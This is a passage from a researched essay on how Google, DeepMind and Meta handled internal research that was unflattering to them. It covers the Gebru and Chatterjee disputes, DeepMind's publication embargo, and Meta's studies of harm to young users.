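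Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said that in his own experience the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Dean said that Google wanted its internal review to rival that of scientific journals. Journal authors get written comments from reviewers and can reply or revise, but according to the staff letter, Google's leaders gave no written feedback. As Bender pointed out, the conference would also have peer-reviewed the paper itself, so a weak paper would still have had to get past independent experts.

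Kacholia's alternative, removing the Google employees' names, is harder to interpret. It would have let the outside authors publish every criticism, so keeping the arguments from the public can't have been Google's only aim. Dean said the gaps had kept Google from being comfortable "putting Google affiliation on it" (The Jakarta Post, 2020). A company may reasonably refuse to put its name on work it considers poor. But removing the names would also have hidden the most newsworthy thing about the paper, that Google's own specialists had these doubts about its technology.

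Dean may sincerely have thought the paper was one-sided, and parts of it probably were. But on the available evidence, Google judged embarrassing papers more strictly than flattering ones. To show otherwise, it would need to cite an enthusiastic paper about language models that it approved and then ordered its researchers to withdraw because they had left out the critics, and it has not done so.

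### Whether Gebru resigned or Google fired her

In his email to the staff, which Platformer also printed, Dean wrote that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and their exact feedback, and had written that she would arrange a date for her departure if Google refused. Dean said the company accepted "her decision to resign".

Gebru says she never resigned. She had asked to discuss a last day after returning from vacation, and Google ended her employment before she got back. Google told her direct reports that it had accepted her resignation, and she learned of it from them. VentureBeat reported at the time that Google also told her that her message to the mailing list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

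The two sides describe Gebru's departure differently but agree on the main events. She set conditions and said she would leave if Google refused them. Google refused and ended her employment immediately. Although Gebru had offered to leave, "fired" seems the more accurate word, because she had proposed negotiating a leaving date and Google instead chose the date itself and gave its own reason for the hurry.

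It is unclear how much the paper contributed to Gebru's departure. Many companies would dismiss a manager who told hundreds of colleagues to stop work on an official programme and seek outside pressure on their employer. Gebru said she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper", and described two years of arguments with senior managers, some of whom had opposed making her a manager because she seemed unhappy. The paper started the final argument, but a researcher who had clashed less with management might have kept their job.

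Gebru's colleagues could still conclude that she had lost her job for criticising language models. Bender asked journalists not to name the other Google authors because she feared for their jobs. She also predicted a "chilling effect" on AI ethics research at companies. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition that called the episode "unprecedented research censorship". Some academics began refusing to review Google's papers for conferences.

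In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell's account after she used software to search her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. It fired her on 19 February, accusing her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal. Her case is weaker evidence than Gebru's about how Google treats research, because Google's stated reason was her handling of files and the dispute did not centre on a paper of hers under review. But within three months the company had removed both leaders of the team it employed to criticise its technology.

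The paper came out in March 2021 anyway. It listed four authors, including Gebru and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with a note that an employer had required some others to remove their names. Thousands of later papers have cited it, and Google's handling of the dispute probably drew more attention to its argument.

### The sensitive topics review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* that Google had a new rule requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up sensitive topics. These included China, the oil industry, bias in Google's services, Covid-19, insurance, religion, self-driving cars, sentiment analysis (software that infers people's feelings) and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had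 gone through this process.

Some of the list is a sensible precaution. A team that builds software to guess people's politics from their photographs could do a lot of harm, and should probably talk to a lawyer first. Google explained in its internal guidance that even projects that seem inoffensive can raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal problems. But it treated these as one category, even though a risk to the people in a dataset calls for different reviewers than a risk to Google's reputation. Reviewing research for reputational risk gives a press officer a say in whether a study of bias in YouTube should be done.

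Reuters found that Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. One was the study of recommendation systems, from which the authors removed every reference to Google products, including YouTube. Another concerned software for understanding foreign languages. According to a Reuters source, its authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after reviewers asked them to. In the published version, they say in one sentence that they used Google Translate and in another that they reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations, so a careful reader can infer that Google Translate made mistakes. Nothing in the paper is false, and it probably wouldn't mislead scientists about the results, but a customer or journalist looking for evidence of Google Translate's errors would be less likely to find it.

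The third was the paper showing that language models can reproduce personal data from their training text. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. On 8 February 2021 one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. In the email, which Reuters obtained, he wrote that when a lawyer makes academics replace a word like "worrying" with something nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in." By his account, the lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive". He said the lawyers had also made the authors remove references to Google technology and the finding that the models leaked copyrighted material.

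Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no objection to the subject, but that the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately, which led to a thorough edit. That plausibly explains the deletion of "breach", which can imply that somebody broke a law. It doesn't explain the deletion of "dangers", which isn't a legal term, or of references to Google's products.

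The main result survived these edits, and replacing "dangers" with "risks" does little harm to science. Deleting the copyright finding was more serious, because authors and publishers would soon be suing AI companies over this question. The finding still became public, because Carlini had co-authors at universities and at OpenAI, and four of them described it in December 2020 on a blog run by the University of California, Berkeley.

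Bender had done something similar when she gave the *Stochastic Parrots* draft to a journalist. She had tenure and did not work for Google. Research with outside partners seems to be much harder to suppress than internal research, which gives a nervous company a reason to allow less collaboration with outsiders.

Gebru said that before 2020, public relations and policy staff had objected to particular words and details in her team's work and "watered down the research results a lot". She had expected the same with *Stochastic Parrots*, and repeatedly asked which section Google wanted her to add or remove.

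### What Google promised in 2021

On the day Google fired Mitchell, its research executives held a staff meeting, and Reuters later heard a recording. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said that teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and guide scientists through the reviews. She said Google would introduce it by the end of June and that most papers would not need extra vetting. Ghahramani told the staff that Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

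Google also put Marian Croak, an engineer and vice president, in charge of ten teams that worked on subjects such as racial bias in algorithms. Bengio, who had supported Gebru, resigned that April.

The executives' reported commitments were mostly about clarity and speed. A researcher can learn sooner from a questionnaire that her study of YouTube will need a lawyer's approval, but the questionnaire doesn't limit what the lawyer may ask her to delete. Gebru had asked, roughly, for the right to see written objections, know who made them and appeal to somebody outside the chain of command. None of the commitments would have given an author any of those rights.

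Google has not published figures on how many papers it delays, changes or refuses, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge whether the process improved after 2021. In 2022 it became public that the company had refused to publish a rebuttal of its own chip-design paper, which shows that arguments over who decides a paper's quality had not ended.

In 2020, Google was using the review to avoid embarrassment and legal trouble. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using a type of model that Google had invented and described in public, Google also wanted to stop giving its inventions to competitors. In February 2023, according to the *Washington Post*, Dean told his staff that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

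### DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2023 Google merged Dean's AI research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. DeepMind had a tradition of open research, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared a Nobel Prize for its AlphaFold system, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The merged laboratory also had to build Gemini to compete with ChatGPT.

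Two years later the *Financial Times* reported on how this had affected publication. It had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Besides the six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, researchers now needed several approvals to publish, as *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also notes. Some papers were never published.

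A DeepMind employee told the *Financial Times* the company had stopped research showing Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on a vulnerability in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile act. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats both claims.

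DeepMind said it still shared a great deal of research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep publishing. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind acknowledged that the policy had changed. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it routinely published them under a responsible disclosure policy, in which researchers first give the affected company a chance to fix the problem.

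There is much less evidence here than for the 2020 dispute. The tightening itself is fairly certain, since several scientists described it and DeepMind partly confirmed it. But the account of the two blocked papers comes from one unnamed employee, and nobody has published the drafts or the emails about them. The ChatGPT paper may have been an ordinary case of responsible disclosure that the researchers experienced as a refusal, but outsiders can't tell without the paper and the dates.

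The rules also affect research that nobody forbids. One scientist told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is "a career killer", because researchers depend on papers for their reputation and their next job. Some left DeepMind over it. Those who stay have a reason to choose subjects that will pass review, and teams working on commercial Gemini products now get more resources than research teams do. A scientist choosing between a study that might improve Gemini and one that might show it is unsafe can see that the first is more likely to get computing power, approval and a publication. Blocking a few papers could therefore be enough to stop researchers from writing others that might show Gemini is unsafe.

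### Telling commercial secrecy from the suppression of bad news

Google has a strong argument for keeping some research to itself. It published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the product that threatened Google's search business. Any company could be expected to become more careful after that. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for scientists, warned that under the new rules DeepMind might release something as important as AlphaFold less readily. That would be a loss to science, but AlphaFold made Google look good. Her complaint is about secrecy, and it would apply even if DeepMind were completely honest about its products' faults.

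One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask what a competitor would gain from a paper and how it would harm Google if the public read it.

| Paper | Would it help a competitor build a better model? | Would it embarrass Google? |
|---|---|---|
| A new method for training Gemini | Yes | No |
| Tests in which Gemini does worse or is less safe than GPT-4 | Hardly | Yes |
| A flaw in ChatGPT | It would help OpenAI fix its product | No, though it could start a quarrel |
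| An explanation of why Gemini fails, including how Google trained it | Yes | Yes |

DeepMind had almost no trade-secret reason to hold back the comparison with GPT-4, since OpenAI could pay for access to Gemini and run the same tests. If DeepMind blocked that paper for the reason its employee gave, it was suppressing bad news. But it may have had an innocent reason, for example that the tests were poor or used an unreleased version of Gemini.

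The ChatGPT paper made a rival look bad, so it doesn't fit the idea that Google simply buries research that makes Google look bad. Perhaps DeepMind feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing flaws in Gemini. If AI companies avoid criticising each other's products for that reason, the public loses some of the best-qualified critics of those products, even if each company is acting sensibly. Such an unspoken truce would be very hard to detect, and one reported paper is far too little to show that it exists.

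The motives of protecting trade secrets and avoiding scandal overlap most when a paper explains why Gemini fails, and such papers are also among the most useful for safety. Suppose a researcher discovers that Gemini gives dangerous medical advice because of the way Google filtered its training data. She can't explain the cause without describing the filter, which competitors would like to know about. A manager who wants to avoid a scandal can therefore truthfully cite secrecy as a reason to refuse the paper. The obvious compromise is to publish the failure and leave out the filter. Secrecy wouldn't justify refusing that version, so when a company blocks such a paper, it matters whether anyone offered to remove the secret details.

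A six-month embargo harms some kinds of research more than others. A good training method is still useful to read about six months later, but a comparison between two chatbots may be obsolete by then. Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025, less than four months after Gemini 2.0, so a researcher who tested 2.0 at its launch and then waited six months would have been publishing the faults of a model Google had already replaced. Google could truthfully answer that it had since released a better one. The reported embargo covers "strategic" papers, and it isn't clear whether DeepMind counts such comparisons among them. If it does, the delay can have much the same effect as a ban.

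### Contracts that outlast the job

DeepMind has not announced any relaxation of its publication rules since 2025. The public changes concern staff and contracts. Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that it had made Hassabis chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the transfer of DeepMind's AI responsibility team to the policy arm will make the team worse at detecting threats.

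In autumn 2026 staff began to challenge the clause in DeepMind's contracts against criticising the company. Wilkins (2026), summarising a *Washington Post* report in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, writes that employees organised a discussion group about the clause and that dozens took part, some comparing it to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff have also petitioned their managers to remove the clause, according to The A.V. Club. Google replied that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

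The clause makes the publication rules harder to examine. Gebru could tell reporters what Kacholia had written to her, and Dean had to answer in public. A DeepMind researcher whose paper was blocked in 2025 would risk breaking her contract by speaking to reporters in the same way, so it isn't surprising that the *Financial Times* had to rely on anonymous sources. Before speaking, she would have to trust Google's assurance that it won't enforce the clause, or pay a lawyer to explain which disclosures of wrongdoing British law protects. One employee told the *Post* that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

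Google is dropping the clause only from new contracts, so people who were there in 2025 still can't talk about a paper being blocked. Recent recruits are free to talk, but they have had little time to see it happen.

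## Google's refusal to publish a rebuttal of its own chip-design paper

In early 2022 Google again refused to publish a paper by its own researchers on grounds of quality. When it had told Gebru that her paper ignored relevant research, outsiders couldn't settle whether that was the real reason, because people disagree about how much a paper should cite. This time experiments could help show who was right, because the paper was about which computer program is best at laying out a chip. The dispute also led to a lawsuit, which put internal emails on the public record.

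### What the *Nature* paper claimed

A modern chip contains huge numbers of tiny logic cells and often hundreds of much larger components, such as blocks of memory, called macros. Designers must decide where each macro goes. If they put two closely connected macros far apart, the wires between them get longer, and the chip may run more slowly and use more power. There are too many possible arrangements to check, and human experts can take weeks to find a good one.

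In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, including Jeff Dean, published "A graph placement methodology for fast chip design" in *Nature*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. An earlier version, "Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2020), describes a program that improves as it trains on more chips and can then place components on chips it has never seen.

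The program, which Google later named AlphaChip, divides the chip's surface into a grid and places the macros one at a time. Other software then arranges the small cells around them. Wiring up the whole chip to judge each layout would take too long, so the program gets a quick estimate called the proxy cost, which combines wire length with how crowded the components and wires are. The lower the proxy cost, the higher the reward. Mirhoseini's team first trained the program for 48 hours on 20 blocks (sections) of Google's own AI chips, a step called pre-training, and then used it on new blocks.

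Google's researchers reported that in under six hours their method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported better results than RePlAce, a free academic program, and than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck.

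### Tests inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, who had a doctorate in chip-design software, managed a Google team evaluating whether the company could sell the method. Much of what is known about the internal dispute comes from his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), a court filing he swore was true. It quotes many internal emails, but he and his lawyers chose which ones.

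In summer 2020 his team wrote a slide deck about a comparison of Google's method with two commercial programs. The team concluded that the commercial programs were competitive with Google's, which made it harder to justify developing Google's "beyond a research tool". *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes what appears to be the same comparison as a clear victory for Google. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks without knowing which method had produced each one. Google's method beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties.

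Chatterjee objected to how the researchers had prepared the entries. He said that Google's 13 first places came from eight variants of its program, while the commercial programs ran on default settings. More than a third of one commercial program's runs failed, and the researchers counted these as losses without finding out why. The judging was blind, but that can't correct for one side having prepared much more carefully.

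In October 2020, Chatterjee told Dean and others that simulated annealing seemed to "reliably outperform" reinforcement learning. In November he circulated a memo, and in the email discussion that followed, he raised the possibility of fraud. Google was negotiating a cloud-computing contract worth about $120 million with a chip-software company, and he feared the company would sign partly because it believed Google had made a breakthrough.

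Managers disagreed about him. Samy Bengio, who had approved Gebru's paper, accused him of undermining colleagues behind their backs. Eli Collins, a vice president, saw him as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling the method to a partner. Megan Kacholia, who ordered Gebru to retract her paper that same month, agreed with Collins. Evidently, the same manager could support one critical researcher and oppose another.

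The two teams agreed on a joint study to reconcile their results. In March 2021 the study found that annealing and reinforcement learning did about equally well on most blocks, but annealing was faster and did better on crowded blocks. Joe Jiang, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, repeated the experiments and got consistent results. If the complaint quotes him fairly, this is probably the best internal evidence for Chatterjee, because Jiang had reason to hope for a different answer. *Nature* published the paper in June 2021 without these results.

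That June, Chatterjee and several colleagues began writing "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement", with help from scientists outside Google. A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with a new one, and running it poorly makes the new method look better than it is.

The rebuttal first compared Google's program with RePlAce on public designs that academics had used for nearly two decades. RePlAce did 26% better on wire length with about 100,000 times less computation. The rebuttal then compared Google's program with simulated annealing. Annealing did better with six hours in total, even though Google's program had six hours plus 48 hours of pre-training on the test blocks. The rebuttal suggested that Google's program did poorly against RePlAce partly because it could only put macros on a coarse grid, which can push small ones further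 apart than necessary.

### The committee's refusal and Chatterjee's dismissal

The team asked for permission to publish in November 2021. Jay Yagnik, a vice president, set up a committee to decide. Yagnik reported to Dean, and the committee's chair, Jon Orwant, reported to Dean through other managers. Chatterjee says he told Yagnik that the committee wasn't independent, and that Yagnik refused to set up an independent one.

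The committee rejected the paper in February 2022, according to Goldie and colleagues, or on 23 March, according to Chatterjee. Orwant later told the court that the paper's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". He added that another team had reproduced the *Nature* results on the original data, which cast doubt on the much worse results that Chatterjee's team had obtained from the same method. Goldie and her co-authors say they also gave the committee short scripts with which the method beat the rebuttal's version of annealing. If true, this is a serious objection, because a comparison proves little if the researchers ran one of the methods badly.

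Chatterjee responded that he would take the matter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the board. Google dismissed him that month. The draft became public on 28 March, according to slides by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, who later tested the method. Chatterjee says he didn't leak it.

Google had given Chatterjee a written warning a year earlier for making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" in an unprofessional tone. The warning lowered his performance rating and made him ineligible for promotion that year. A Google investigator told the court that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence for his suspicion of fraud, but Chatterjee denies saying so. He also alleges that a manager told Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a co-author of the rebuttal, that Google was denying him a promotion partly because he had spent so much time on it.

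Chatterjee sued in May 2022 for whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination. In the most recent widely reported step, in July 2023, a California judge tentatively rejected Google's request to throw out his claims, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true.

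Even a trial might not settle whether the *Nature* paper is correct. The California law Chatterjee relies on protects employees who had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation, so he could win even if the paper is right.

### The first outside tests

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, ran the first detailed outside tests. Andrew Kahng had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* and written a commentary to accompany it, but he was also the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to beat. Google had released much of its code in January 2022, and Kahng's team reconstructed two important parts whose code it could use but not read. The team tested three chip designs in each of two manufacturing technologies and found that simulated annealing and human experts generally did better than Google's method.

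Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined these results with those of *Stronger Baselines* in *The False Dawn* (2023), which *Communications of the ACM* published the next year as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He argued that the *Nature* paper withheld critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results, and that it cherry-picked those results.

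Markov ran no new experiments, so his article doesn't count as a third test. He had co-written *Stronger Baselines* and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues say he disclosed neither fact in the article. The publisher has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

*Nature* began its own investigation in September 2023 and added a note that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims. Kahng retracted his commentary the same month because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Goldie and her co-authors say an editor told them that "little" in the paper needed correcting. This is good evidence against the allegation of fraud, but outsiders still don't have the Google chip designs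 needed to repeat the main experiments.

### The authors' reply and the 2026 retest

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie and her co-authors argued that the San Diego team hadn't tested the method they published:

- The team skipped pre-training, which Goldie and her co-authors compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. On one public design, the program needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach what it could do in six hours with it.
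- It used 26 processes to gather experience for the program instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16.
- It stopped training too early on at least four of the six test cases.
- It tested older chip technologies (45 and 12 nanometres), while Google's chips used 7 nanometres or less.

The first objection was a strong one, but it doesn't apply to *Stronger Baselines*, whose authors did pre-train the program.

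Goldie and her co-authors also pointed out that Google had used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips. They argued that the company would hardly risk a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. This is convincing evidence that the layouts are good, but it doesn't show that Google needed reinforcement learning to produce them, because another program might have done just as well.

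The San Diego team then repeated its tests to address most of these objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which reports the results, passed peer review in December 2025. The researchers started from the pre-trained program that Google had released in 2024, used 256 processes and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested. They also added 7-nanometre designs. On the only 7-nanometre design that Google had made public, they got a slightly better proxy cost than Google had published, so they were probably running the program correctly.

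The table gives their results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor design with 220 macros, in 45-nanometre technology.

| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Wire in the finished layout | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 0.31 |
| Commercial program (Cadence) | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 2.64 |
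| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | Not applicable |

AlphaChip had the second-best proxy cost but used the most wire. The human experts had the worst proxy cost and used the second-least wire. A program can therefore become very good at lowering the proxy cost without improving the finished chip much.

AlphaChip had one of its worst results on BlackParrot. Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine combinations of design and technology and had a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip did better on timing in more than half. The commercial program used less wire than AlphaChip in all nine.

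The retest partly supported Google on pre-training. On a 7-nanometre design with 532 macros, the program failed to learn from scratch but succeeded when pre-trained. Annealing got a slightly better proxy cost, however. On three smaller test cases, pre-training saved little time.

Cheng and colleagues still used fewer processors than the *Nature* team. They defend this by citing Google's documentation, which suggests that running fewer processes slows training without making the result worse. They also couldn't test the Google chip designs behind the *Nature* paper's main claim, so Google's method may do better on those than on public ones. A team at Google says it has reproduced the *Nature* results, but as of November 2025 Cheng's team knew of no published reproduction by anyone else.

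### What an impartial procedure would have needed

The later tests support the rebuttal's main conclusion, that older methods can match or beat Google's. They don't show that the rebuttal's experiments were sound, so the committee may have been right about the draft. But it was badly placed to judge, because publication would have embarrassed Dean, who was senior to both the chair and the man who set up the committee. Even if Orwant judged the paper entirely on its merits, Chatterjee's team had no good reason to trust the refusal.

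Google may also have held the two papers to different standards. According to Chatterjee, Google submitted the original to *Nature* without the normal publication review. If so, the flattering paper skipped a check that Google had accused Gebru of rushing, while the embarrassing one went to a special committee. Google could answer this by producing the approval record. Orwant also told Chatterjee that the committee would not examine the *Nature* authors' conduct and referred him to the personnel department, whose staff were poorly qualified to judge chip experiments.

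An impartial committee would have needed members who didn't report to Dean. Outside experts could have served under a confidentiality agreement, though it would have been hard to find any with no stake in the answer. Kahng had helped create RePlAce, and Markov had co-written the rebuttal. The committee would have done better to rely on a contest whose rules both teams had accepted before seeing any results. The teams could have agreed on the blocks, computing power and tuning time, and judged finished layouts instead of proxy costs.

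Each team should have run its own method, so that neither could accuse the other of running its method badly. When Goldie's team produced scripts that beat the rebuttal's annealing, Chatterjee's team should have had a chance to inspect them and respond. Google would also have had to commit in advance to publishing the outcome, including a correction in *Nature* if its method lost.

The committee should also have kept the scientific question separate from Chatterjee's behaviour. He had accused colleagues of fraud, which a company can reasonably investigate, but whether he was rude or wrong about fraud does not affect whether annealing works. Yagnik, who set up the committee, also asked for permission to dismiss Chatterjee, according to the complaint.

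Google could more simply have let a journal's reviewers judge the rebuttal. Its stated objection was to the rebuttal's quality, not to the disclosure of secrets. It had already released much of the code, and the comparison with RePlAce used public designs. In 2020 Google had been willing to let the *Stochastic Parrots* paper appear without its employees' names. It could have let Chatterjee's team submit the rebuttal with a note that Google disagreed, and sent the reviewers the scripts it believed proved the rebuttal wrong.

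## Meta's lawyers and its internal research on harm to users

Meta's best-documented disputes over unwelcome findings concern social media and virtual reality, not AI models. They matter here because Meta is also a large AI developer, and lawsuits have forced it to hand over drafts, chat messages and notes of its lawyers' advice. Google's disputes were mostly about papers that researchers wanted to publish, but Meta's lawyers also edited documents meant only for colleagues and executives.

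### The Instagram studies that Frances Haugen disclosed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (as Meta was then called), gave thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper's series about them, "The Facebook Files", began that September. One of the first articles was about teenagers on Instagram.

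The *Journal* quoted a slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to a later slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram. Meta's researchers used focus groups, diary studies and online surveys in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they also surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to records of their Instagram activity.

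Meta's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, replied that the *Journal* had misread the studies, some of which relied on only 40 teenagers. The "one in three" figure referred to girls who had already said they had body image problems, not to all girls, and most of this group said Instagram made no difference or helped. On the 11 other problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Only about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they believed had started on Instagram.

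Meta was right about the "one in three" figure, although its own staff had written the misleading slide. It was also right that these surveys couldn't establish cause, since a girl can't know how she would have felt without the app. For the same reason, they don't show that Instagram relieves loneliness. And although 1% is a small share, it is 100,000 people if 10 million teenagers use an app.

Meta did act on some of this research. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper on the company's internal studies, lists 70 recommendations from them and describes Project Daisy, an attempt to relieve teenagers' stress by hiding like counts on posts. Internal documents suggest that Meta also hoped the change would improve its reputation. According to the *Journal*, tests found no improvement in overall well-being, but in 2021 Meta let users hide like counts.

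After Haugen's leak, Meta paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. It also restricted some internal safety forums that employees had been free to read. Documents that other employees later gave to Congress describe new rules for research on sensitive topics, including children and harassment. Within weeks of the leak, lawyers were suggesting that researchers do the most sensitive work under attorney-client privilege and avoid words such as "illegal" in their reports.

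### Project Mercury

In November 2025 a newly unsealed court filing described another study, "Project Mercury". Lawyers for American school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies had obtained internal documents about it. The project began in 2019 and was meant to explore how Meta's apps affected political polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social life, according to Morris in *Allegations against Meta*.

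In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with Nielsen, a survey company, to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others), according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts say that Meta then cancelled further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One employee insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another asked whether Meta would look like the cigarette makers who hid evidence of harm, Firstpost reports.

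Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study's method was flawed. LegalReader quotes him as saying that the study was a pilot for a larger project designed to overcome "expectation effects", and that Meta stopped because the pilot failed to overcome them.

Expectation effects are a real problem. Patients in a drug trial don't know whether they got the medicine or a placebo, but people who give up Facebook for a week know they have done so. Someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it, and therefore report feeling better. But Stone went too far when he said the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform". Expectations could account for all of the improvement, some of it or very little. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, and checked whether those who expected nothing also felt better.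 It could also have asked a comparison group to give up some other app. Meta hasn't published the data, so outsiders can't tell how far it explored these possibilities.

Other experiments suggest that the effect is real but small. In 2020 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that people paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks felt slightly better, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott and a larger team ran a similar experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 US election, and in 2025 reported improvements of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. They had the same difficulty with expectations but published anyway. Meta cooperated with the second experiment, which is evidence against the idea that it suppresses all such studies.

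Meta probably would not have cancelled Mercury if people had felt worse without Facebook, but it would have had a decent reason to treat that result differently. If people expect to feel better and instead feel worse, their expectations can't explain the change. It is more suspicious that Meta gave up on the question after identifying a flaw it could have tried to fix.

The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to a Reuters report carried by MTV Lebanon. If Meta thought the pilot was worthless, it may have believed this answer. The reported result also wasn't specifically about teenage girls. But Congress would have learned more if Meta had described the pilot and explained what was wrong with it.

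### The virtual-reality researchers

In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about research at Reality Labs, the part of Meta that makes virtual-reality headsets. The employees alleged that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies of young people's safety. They also said Meta discouraged researchers from collecting evidence that children under 13 were using its headsets. Two of them, the former researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the day after the *Post*'s report.

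Their most specific example came from Germany, where Sattizahn and a colleague interviewed a mother who said she didn't let her sons talk to strangers in virtual reality. Her teenage son then told them that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. According to the researchers, their boss ordered them to delete the recording and every written record of what the teenager had said.

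Meta said its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being.

Privacy law might well explain why Meta would delete a recording that identified a young boy, but it is a much weaker reason for deleting an anonymous note that a family had reported such an incident. The 180 studies average about four a month, which is a lot of research. But the figure excludes studies the company refused and anything lawyers removed from those it approved, as does Jeff Dean's count of Google's papers on responsible AI.

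Two judges have been reluctant to let jurors hear much of this evidence. A Los Angeles judge restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a trial about social media addiction. In a federal case in Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it outright but doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to claims about Instagram and Facebook, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

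### How privilege can hide research, and when it fails

Attorney-client privilege lets people ask a lawyer frank questions without worrying that an opponent will read them in court. It protects the conversation, not the underlying facts, so Meta can't make a study secret by emailing it to a lawyer. But it can cover a lawyer's advice about what to study, how to word the results and whether to publish them. If a company drops a study on legal advice, the privileged conversation may be the only record of why.

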